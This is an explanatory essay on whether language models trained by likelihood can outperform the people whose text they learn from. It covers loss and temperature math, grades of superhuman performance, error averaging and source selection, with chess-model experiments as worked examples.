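# Whether models trained by likelihood can exceed their training data, and what that means for oversight

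## What likelihood training does, and what it would mean to exceed the data

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. In the first stage of training, called likelihood training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to a very large body of text, most of it by human writers. This stage scores the model on how well it predicts what somebody wrote, whether or not the writer was right. The model's sources are the people and systems that produced the training data.

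*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that language models learn to mimic people, yet show capabilities beyond those of any one person. This conflicts less than it seems to with the natural guess that a model trained by likelihood can at best equal its sources, because "beyond" has several meanings and because the systems in use today have gone through much more than likelihood training. The question matters in practice because anyone who supervises or tests a model has to judge its work, and that gets harder once the work is better than their own.

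### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how these predictions are scored. Given "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The other tokens in the sentence get their probabilities in the same way. The score is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

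Suppose the model gave 0.2 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.1 to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.54, is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, here about 4.6, as if the model had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens at each step. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a great deal if the probability was close to 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, batch after batch, to lower the average. Since the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, lowering this average is the same as raising the likelihood of the text.

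### Why the lowest loss goes to a perfect copy

Most openings have more than one continuation in the data. Imagine that a great many writers complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and that 60% write Canberra (correctly), 30% Sydney and 10% Melbourne. Let p stand for these shares and q for the model's probabilities. The average loss is then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

A model that copies the shares exactly has a loss of 0.898, while one that gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2% has a loss of 1.212. The second model is therefore worse by the standard of likelihood training, even though it would name the right city far more often.

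The gap between the two losses, 0.314, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln (p(x)/q(x)) = H(p, q) − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the part of the loss that no model can remove because the writers differ. The divergence is never negative. Since ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, −D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln (q(x)/p(x)) is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which cannot be above zero. The divergence is zero only when q equals p everywhere. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the data distribution, including its mistakes. The divergence increases sharply when the model gives almost no probability to something the sources do write, but only slightly when it spreads a little probability over things they never write.

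*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a dataset from several sources, each equally likely to have answered any given question. The model with the lowest loss is the plain average of the sources' distributions, and the paper proves that samples drawn from it unaltered cannot score higher than the best source.

Their result assumes that every prompt has some chance of appearing in training, but real prompts are mostly new. Even in chess, as Zhang and colleagues point out, few positions after about the fifteenth move have occurred before, because the number of possible games is so large. The data do not determine the prediction on a new prompt, so the output depends on how the model extends the patterns it has learned. Much of the disagreement about imitation concerns new prompts, which the theorem does not cover.

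### Sampling, post-training and pass@k

A base model is a model that has been trained by likelihood on a large body of text and has had no further training. Developers generate text from it by sampling one token at a time from its probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. As Karan and Du (2025) describe in *Reasoning with Sampling*, this adjustment raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one.

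q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(x′)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the rule squares them, and the 60, 30 and 10% of the Australian example become 78, 20 and 2%. At T = 0.25 Canberra has 94%. Lowering the temperature turns a model that is right as often as its sources into one that is nearly always right, provided that the most common answer is correct. If most writers had put Sydney, the same setting would have made the model almost always wrong.

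Moving probability toward outputs that a model already favours is a form of sharpening. Karan and Du point out that lowering the temperature is often mistaken for sharpening whole answers, when it actually acts on one token at a time. Suppose an answer can open with word A, which has 40% of the probability and only one possible ending, or with word B, which has 60% and three equally likely endings. The A answer is the most likely single answer, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers, then rescaling them to sum to 100%, raises the A answer to 57%. Doing the same token by token favours B at the first word, so the A answer drops to 31%.

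Post-training covers everything done after the base model. Part of it is still imitation, in which developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations by paid writers. Cunningham (2023) observes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that this mainly shifts the weight toward one particular set of sources. In preference tuning, people compare the model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely, so the model follows how people rate as well as how they write. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Karan and Du describe reinforcement learning as the dominant way of improving models' reasoning.

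The stages are less distinct than they were, because some developers add a further round of likelihood training on machine-written reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports that Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said on a podcast that this round brings models about 80% of the way to the level they reach after reinforcement learning.

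What a model usually produces and what it can produce are different things, and researchers measure the second with pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied it to 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate the figure reliably they drew n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and worked out the chance that a random set of k attempts includes a success:

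pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over problems

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs contain the success, so pass@2 is one half. Higher temperatures suit larger values of k because they produce a wider range of attempts. For one of the smaller models tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

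Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from a hundred. It solved 44.5% when Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability, so most of the gain came from the tests. Even so, pass@k at large k has become a standard way to measure what a base model can already do, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it to look for abilities that reinforcement learning might have added. Pass@k can mislead when answers are short, because twenty random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 99.7% of the time.

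### Better than whom?

Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance, each with a threshold that the model's average squared error must not exceed. An invented example shows how far apart these thresholds can be. Three people estimate the heights of two towers, both 100 metres tall. Ana says 100 and 130, Ben says 70 and 100, and Carla says 118 and 82. In the table, a is the true answer, âᵢ is person i's answer, n is the number of people, and E is an average over questions.

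| Grade | The model's error is no higher than | Formula for the bar | Bar in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's errors | (1/n) Σᵢ E(a − âᵢ)² | 408 |
| Medium | the error of their averaged answer | E(a − (1/n) Σᵢ âᵢ)² | 16 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | minᵢ E(a − âᵢ)² | 324 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | E minᵢ (a − âᵢ)² | 0 |

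Averaging does very well here because some guesses are too high and others too low. If the three people had guessed 101, 130 and 130 for each tower, their average would be 20 metres out, while the first person would be only one metre out. So either the medium or the strong bar can be the higher one, as Cunningham notes. The same is true of the medium and super-strong bars, despite the name. If two people guess 70 and 130, their average is exact, though each is 30 metres out.

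The strong grade is close to what Zhang and colleagues define as transcendence, where the trained model earns a higher average reward on a task than the best of its sources. Transcendence is relative to the data, so a chess model can transcend the weak players whose games it learned from and still lose to any serious club player.

Producing something that no source would produce is a separate matter, and the result need not be an improvement. At a high enough temperature, any model emits text that nobody would write. Cunningham's more interesting example is a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which arguably no living writer could produce. A new theorem with a correct proof is both novel and good, which is why mathematics features so heavily in this debate.

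How much an experiment can settle depends on what the experimenter knows about the sources. Zhang and colleagues capped the ratings of the players in their training games, so they could tell from the model's own rating whether it passed the best of them. Abreu and colleagues simulated the experts, each with a limited area of knowledge, which makes even the super-strong grade testable. For a model that learned from the open internet, nobody has a list of sources, let alone their scores, so researchers can only compare it with the people who took the test. Comparing it with the average test-taker gives evidence about the weak grade. Comparing it with a few specialists can support a claim about the strong grade, but that claim is only as good as the choice of specialists.

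Many benchmarks also use human labels as the answer key. Cunningham argues that super-strong performance wouldn't show up on those benchmarks, because any disagreement with the labellers counts as an error. He suggests photographing new dogs, or blurring old photographs of dogs, so that the correct answer no longer depends on what a labeller could see. Program tests and proof checkers also avoid this problem because they establish that an answer is right, though they don't establish that no person could have found it.

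Cunningham expects imitation to reach the weak, medium and strong grades easily, by cancelling noise and pooling specialists. Reaching the super-strong grade would require combining what different people know, extrapolating better than people do, or using knowledge that people have but can't state. In 2023 he found little evidence of superhuman performance by imitation. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but those systems were not trained by likelihood alone.

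### The argument for a ceiling

The best-known case against relying on imitation comes from the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) says that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing human data cannot contain them. Silver and Sutton also argued that the supply of good data was running out and that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing".

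They add that imitation passes on mistakes. An agent that had learned from human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, which a pure imitator never does. They think preference tuning does not solve this, because a model cannot discover a strategy that its human raters fail to appreciate. They propose letting systems learn from the consequences of their own actions.

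Sutton has not softened his position. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports a July 2026 speech in which he said that the human-data approach had reached its limit and could not generate new knowledge. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, a milder view, that language modelling alone will not lead to superhuman AI, had "quietly, become mainstream in the industry".

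Of these arguments, the one about slowing progress has held up worst. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Silver and Sutton's description does not fit 2026, though it fits the period in which they wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. However, the sample of code is small, and it is unclear from a falling loss whether the gain came from human text or machine-written text.

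Any fluent model produces sentences that appear nowhere in its data, so although a theorem that nobody has stated is also absent from the data, that absence cannot be the only obstacle to producing it. People often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so a ceiling set by raters' judgement may be well above one set by their writing.

The opposing view is that a model that predicts text by very many people can draw on more knowledge than any one of them has, so its ability isn't limited to that of the best source. Some who hold this view add that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it did.

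### The system and its likelihood training

Silver and Sutton's favourite example, AlphaProof, mixes both kinds of learning. This Google DeepMind system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its reinforcement-learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. Today's leading language models also mix methods, adding reinforcement learning to a base model and often some search, in which the system generates many candidates and keeps the best. If such a system exceeds people, that does not show whether likelihood training alone could do so.

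Informed people disagree about how much credit likelihood training deserves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as a sign that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Both could be right if post-training in those years drew out capabilities that earlier likelihood training had produced.

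Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to quantify the division using reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models whose base versions predict text equally well, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35 to 75%. By that estimate, roughly half of the progress is not reflected in the base model's loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The figure also does not separate imitation from reinforcement, because post-training includes fine-tuning on demonstrations, which is likelihood training too.

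## Averaging out the errors of many sources

The best-understood way for likelihood training to outperform its sources is to remove mistakes that the sources do not share. The idea predates language models. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from a personality test whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted their ratings from the test scores. The formulas never used the true diagnoses, yet their predictions correlated with those diagnoses at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings. People get tired or distracted and rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula applies their usual policy every time.

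Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better still, at 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average did not improve it further (0.33), since averaging had already removed much of the random error. The average was more accurate than the typical psychologist, but it fell short of transcendence because the best single psychologist reached 0.39.

### Why plain sampling only matches the average source

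The theorem of Zhang and colleagues that unaltered samples cannot beat the best source, their Proposition 1, has a short proof. Write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that source i, one of k, answers question x with y. The trained model is then the average

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Let r(x, y) be the reward for an answer, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let R be the average reward over the test questions. Then

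R(f̄) = Eₓ Σ_y f̄(y|x) r(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ Eₓ Σ_y fᵢ(y|x) r(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The second step replaces f̄ by its definition and moves the sum over sources to the front, which is allowed because the reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest member, which completes the proof. If three sources get 50, 60 and 70% of the questions right, the model gets 60% at temperature 1, the same as someone who picks one of the three sources at random for each question.

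The proof assumes that every source answers every question equally often. It fails if people write more about what they know, because the better sources on a question then supply more of the answers to it.

### How low temperature acts as a vote

Lowering the temperature changes the result because the reward is no longer an average over the sources. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, so if the most common answer has probability a and some other answer has probability b, their ratio becomes (b/a)^(1/T). Since b/a is below 1, this ratio goes to zero as T does, and at temperature 0 the model always gives the most common answer.

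By Proposition 2, if always giving the most common answer (temperature 0) scores higher than the best source, then so does sampling at every temperature below some threshold. As the temperature falls toward 0, the model's probabilities approach those at 0, so its score approaches the score there. If that score is higher than the best source's, the model's score must also be higher once the temperature is low enough.

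Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. The vote also counts all of a source's answers, weighted by how often it gives them, rather than just its most frequent one. Suppose two sources each give the right answer 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the first gives wrong answer A and the second gives wrong answer B. Each source's most frequent answer is wrong, but in the average of the two, the right answer has 40% and A and B have 30% each, so at temperature 0 the model is always right.

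Even a single source can be enough. In Proposition 3, the source guesses at random a fraction g of the time and is otherwise always right. With m possible answers, it gives each wrong answer with probability g/m and the right one with probability 1 − g + g/m. The right answer is therefore more likely than any wrong one by 1 − g, which is positive unless the source always guesses. With ten possible answers and g = 0.9, the source is right 19% of the time and gives each wrong answer 9% of the time. A model trained on this source makes no mistakes at temperature 0, because it always picks the most likely answer.

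Real networks come close to this. In *Who Said What* (2017), researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits after changing many of the training labels to a random wrong digit. The best network misread 1.01% of new digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. The researchers corrupted the labels once, before training, so the network could not average several labels for the same image. It had to pool the labels of similar images, much as a language model must pool the answers to similar questions when few questions occur twice.

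Proposition 4 replaces the lone guesser with k specialists, each always right on one kind of question and guessing at random on the rest. On any question one specialist knows the answer, so the right answer leads by 1/k. Ten specialists choosing among ten possible answers produce the same 19% and 9% as the guesser above. At temperature 0 the model is right about everything, and no specialist can match it as long as the test covers at least two specialities. This result depends heavily on the random guessing. If the other nine specialists all believed the same falsehood, they would outvote the one who knew the answer nine to one.

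### Popular mistakes

The table gives the chance that the model correctly answers each of two hypothetical questions. On the first, 40% of the answers in the data are right, and six different wrong answers make up 10% each. On the second, 40% are also right, but one wrong answer makes up 45% and five others make up 3% each.

| Temperature | Six wrong answers at 10% each | One wrong answer at 45% |
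|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The sources are right equally often in both cases. In the second, lowering the temperature moderately helps a little because it makes the rare mistakes less likely, but lowering it further makes the popular mistake the model's usual answer. If every source had the same 40% chance of being right, the model would be more accurate than any of them at a temperature of 0.5 and get nothing right at 0.

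Accuracy on a whole test at temperature 0 is the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the same limit for a vote among many samples from one model. If 70% of a test's questions were of the first kind and 30% of the second, accuracy would rise from 40% to 70%. The model would still do worse than a source who scored 75%.

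Adding sources does not cure a shared mistake. Suppose that each of N voters is right with probability p, and that c is the average correlation between one voter's being right and another's. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the share of correct votes then has the variance

(p(1 − p)/N) · (1 + (N − 1)c)

If the correlation c between voters is zero, the variance shrinks toward zero as voters join, and the outcome becomes predictable. If c is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)c. N correlated voters give the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred voters are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 5.

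Many people can make the same mistake. In 2025 more than 143,000 people drew a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, choosing each move by vote. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35% of them voted on the fifth move for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and that it came within 700 votes of being played. The game is a poor guide to how strangers' errors combine, because these voters had coaches and a forum.

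Language models share mistakes too, which matters more as developers train on more machine-written text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this agreement, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

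*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes this shortfall to correlated errors, but part of it may also come from giving the weakest models' votes the same weight as the best model's. Under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues, a new model trained equally on the answers of all 15 and run at temperature 0 would give the same answers as the vote, so it would score below the best of the 15.

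### Chess models trained on weaker players

In a blog post about their work, Zhang and colleagues imagine a man who has never played chess, facing a decent opponent in an auditorium full of players rated 1000. He plays whichever move the audience shouts loudest. Each player in the audience blunders now and then, but a majority rarely blunders at the same moment, so he plays better than any of them would alone.

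To test this on real players, the researchers trained models with 50 million parameters on games played on the chess site Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model, called a ChessFormer, was trained on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, where 1500 is about average. The ChessFormers learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played a hundred games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, which the researchers had themselves rated at 1552, 1842 and 2142. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

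At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both played at about 1500. The first was roughly 500 points stronger than the best players in its data. The model trained on players rated below 1500 played at about their level but no higher.

An earlier family of chess models, Maia, had shown a similar effect. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, trained nine models on players at different levels and noticed that each played above the level of its training games. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. This prompted Zhang and colleagues to study the question. But Maia still makes many human-like blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that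 exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, and averaging does not remove a blunder that is also the model's first choice.

Zhang and colleagues then examined where the improvement came from. They took 100 games that the model trained on the weakest players had played against the lowest level of Stockfish at a temperature of 0.001. For every move the model made, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The estimated chance averaged 37.8% at temperature 1 and 39.95% at 0.001, a gain of 2.15 percentage points. The gain came mainly from a small number of positions where the chance of winning rose sharply, in some cases by more than 5 points. This would be expected if the weaker players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make game-losing mistakes. The model still chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 29.6% of the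 time, up from 22.6%, so its strength came more from avoiding bad moves than from finding the best ones.

This experiment differs slightly from the theory. The propositions treat an answer as a single unit, but a ChessFormer writes its moves one character at a time and the vote happens at each character, so its play only approximates a vote on moves. If 40% of players would make a particular queen move and 20% would make each of three different knight moves, the model at temperature 0 starts by writing N for knight, although the queen move is the most popular.

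### Why stronger players leave less to remove

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Presumably a larger share of the better players' mistakes comes from things they all fail to understand. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and calculated the entropy of the moves in positions that occurred more than a hundred times. Entropy is high when players spread their choices over many moves. It was highest among players rated below 1000, lower among those below 1300, and lowest among those below 1500.

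The order fits the explanation, but three models are weak evidence. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endings. Entropy also counts a disagreement between two good moves the same as one between a good move and a blunder. All three models ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play without being given the board.

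Results from a larger model make it less likely that the last explanation is complete. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a 355-million-parameter model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games, with both players' ratings at the start of each record. In live games, they set Allie's rating to match its opponent's and sampled at temperature 1. It performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, close to what Proposition 1 would predict, but only at 2136 against players rated around 2500. Always playing its likeliest move at a rating setting of 2500 raised its performance against those stronger players by 124 points to 2260, still well below the level of the people it was imitating.

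Allie closed the gap only after the researchers added a search through continuations, guided by the model's predictions of human moves and results, which raised its performance rating to 2528. Strong players calculate several moves ahead. A network that produces each move in one pass may fail to reproduce the results of that calculation, and lowering the temperature cannot add what the network never learned to imitate.

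### Labels, reading questions and invented facts

Errors can average out even when each source makes them consistently, as long as they differ between sources. Zhang and colleagues show this in a simulation with five labellers who sort points into ten classes, each consistently applying a slightly wrong rule. A model trained on 10,000 labels, each from a randomly chosen labeller, beat the best labeller when the labellers' rules differed enough and the temperature was low.

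They also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower sampling temperatures improved the scores, so the removal of errors is not limited to chess. But the test cannot show transcendence, because we don't know how the models' sources would score.

Abreu and colleagues avoided that problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They started from a network of about 54,500 facts about 25,000 people, places and other entities, and gave every entity a fictional name so that no model could have encountered it in training. They gave each simulated source a fixed share of these facts and a false version of each of the others, made by replacing an entity with a random one of the same type, such as one country with another. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million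 short paragraphs written by these sources, and had it complete the original facts.

With 100 sources that each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed near 20%, in line with Proposition 1. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 sources agree on the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. The number of sources matters as much as what each one knows. With only three such sources, 51% of the questions (0.8³) have no source that knows the answer, and when exactly one source knows it, the three usually give different answers, so the vote is tied.

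This is a very strong demonstration of the mechanism, but Abreu and colleagues designed the simulation so that the errors were independent. They acknowledge that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, so a vote is not always reliable. Nobody has measured how often the right answer to a question is also the most common one in text from the open internet.

### How far the removal of errors can go

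Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not devise. They have shown only that low temperature removes errors. On a question that the sources have answered, the model at temperature 0 returns the most common answer among them.

Over a long task, however, avoiding errors can produce a result that none of the sources would have managed. Suppose a calculation takes 50 steps, and each source gets any given step right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered. A source completes the calculation without a mistake about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ is 0.5%). A model that always takes the most common step, as it does at temperature 0, completes it correctly every time. The finished calculation may appear nowhere in the data, even though each step does. But if the most common choice is wrong at even one step, the model fails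 every time, and retrying doesn't help because it repeats the same steps.

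## Choosing the right source and combining what different sources know

The proof that plain sampling only matches the average source assumes that every source answers every question equally often. But hydrologists write much of the text about groundwater, and entomologists write much of the text about beetles. A model that copies the mixture on each topic therefore gives more weight to the people who know that topic. Cunningham calls this effect specialization, and Abreu and colleagues call it skill selection. It doesn't depend on a vote among sources, so a model can outperform all of its sources even at temperature 1.

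### Two specialists

Suppose a hydrologist and an entomologist each get 90% of the questions in their own field right and 50% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 70%. A model trained on this text and sampled at temperature 1 answers a question about water as the hydrologist would 90% of the time and as the entomologist would 10% of the time, so it is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time. The same calculation applies to questions about insects, so the model scores 86% on the whole test.

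Abreu and colleagues give a general condition for two sources, a and b. Let r_a be the average reward that source a earns on a question (here, the chance of a right answer), and let g_a be the share of the text on that question that a wrote. If the model beats both sources, then

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. Each source must tend to write more where it is the better of the two. Their proof starts by assuming that the model beats both sources and adds the two resulting inequalities, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

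The exact condition takes only a little more algebra. Since the two shares add up to one, the model's score on a question is

g_a r_a + g_b r_b = ½(r_a + r_b) + ½(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

Over the whole test, the term ½(r_a + r_b) averages out to the midpoint between the two sources' scores. The better source is above that midpoint by half the difference between the scores. The model therefore beats both sources exactly when

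E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > |E[r_a − r_b]|

The hydrologist and the entomologist differ by 0.4 in reward and 0.8 in frequency in each field. Within each field, both gaps favour the same person, so the left side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The right side is zero because the two score equally well overall. The model outscores them by half of 0.32, or 16 points.

The difference between the two conditions matters when one source is better overall. Suppose Ines scores 90% in her own field and 60% in Omar's, while Omar scores 70% in his field and 50% in hers. Ines averages 75% and Omar 60%. If each writes 60% of the text in their own field, the left side is 0.05, above zero but below the required 0.15, and the model scores 70%, worse than Ines. If that share is 90%, the left side rises to 0.20 and the model scores 77.5%.

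On any single question, the model's score at temperature 1 is a weighted average of its sources' scores, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Choosing the right source for each question can at most bring the model up to the best source on that question, which is roughly Cunningham's super-strong bar. A lower temperature can still remove the specialists' random errors, but not the mistakes they repeat.

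### When most people are wrong

Selection can produce the right answer even when most of the people writing about a subject are wrong. Suppose an expert writes ten articles on a subject, and nine people who share a false belief write one each. Ten of the nineteen articles then give the right answer, so a model at temperature 0 gives it every time.

Abreu and colleagues tested selection with the same network of invented facts they had used to test error removal. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters, which served as fields of expertise, and gave each simulated source only 1% or 10% of the facts, spread unevenly over the clusters. A source that knew a share s of a cluster wrote down each fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, sources wrote only as much about a field as they knew, while at lower values they also wrote about things they didn't know. With enough sources, the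 models came close to perfect accuracy, even when each source knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as α went from 0.8 to 1.

Even at those values of α, false statements can outnumber true ones. Suppose each of a hundred sources knows a different hundredth of the facts and nothing else. At α = 0.8, each of the 99 sources that don't know a fact still writes about it 20% of the time, so there are about 20 false statements for every true one. At α = 0.99, there is roughly one false statement for each true one. The simulation generated false statements by random substitution, so they rarely matched each other, and the truth could still be the most common answer. If all 99 had shared a misconception, it would have been far more common than the truth at α = 0.8. So when α is below 1, the high accuracy probably comes partly from voting as well as from selection.

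On some subjects, the least knowledgeable people write the most text. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as examples. When asked in October 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them as though they were facts, presumably because astrologers write most of the text about star signs. If the hydrologist and the entomologist each wrote 90% of the text in the other's field, the model would score 54%, well below either of them.

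### Asking for a stronger player

Text also contains signs of how skilled its author is, and a model that uses them can predict the next token better. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for an estimate of player skill inside a model trained on the moves of chess games. He used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations. The probe separated players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 significantly better than a probe on an untrained network did. It worked best at the final layer, so Karvonen suggested that the estimate of skill influences the choice of move there.

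Developers can also state the skill outright. Allie, the chess model that takes both players' ratings at the start of each game, works this way, and so does Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained on games from Lichess. Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves that people make, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search. It represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for the weak end of the scale and one for the strong end:

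e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes this as movement along a single straight line from weak to strong. A rating of 1500 is a mix of 70% weak and 30% strong, while 3000, about the highest rating that people reach, is 40% weak and 60% strong.

The model seems to keep what it has learned at a low rating but use it differently. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier version, Maia-2, on more than a million positions where it blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in its internal activations. The probes were right about 96% of the time at every rating setting. They then retrained only the final layer, which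 turns those activations into moves. At settings below 1200, this raised the share of new positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%.

That is a large amount of hidden ability, but Maia-2 already showed it at its highest setting. Jiao and colleagues chose the positions for that reason and retrained the final layer to produce the moves that Maia-2 makes at that setting. Their experiment is good evidence that imitating a weak player can conceal strong play, but it isn't evidence of play better than that of the strongest players in the data.

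Setting a model's skill level by stating it works less well near the top of the range. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that, without search, Allie was roughly even with players rated below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against those rated above 2400. A perfect imitation of those stronger players would score 50% against them. The researchers noted that Allie lost pieces in ways that strong players do not.

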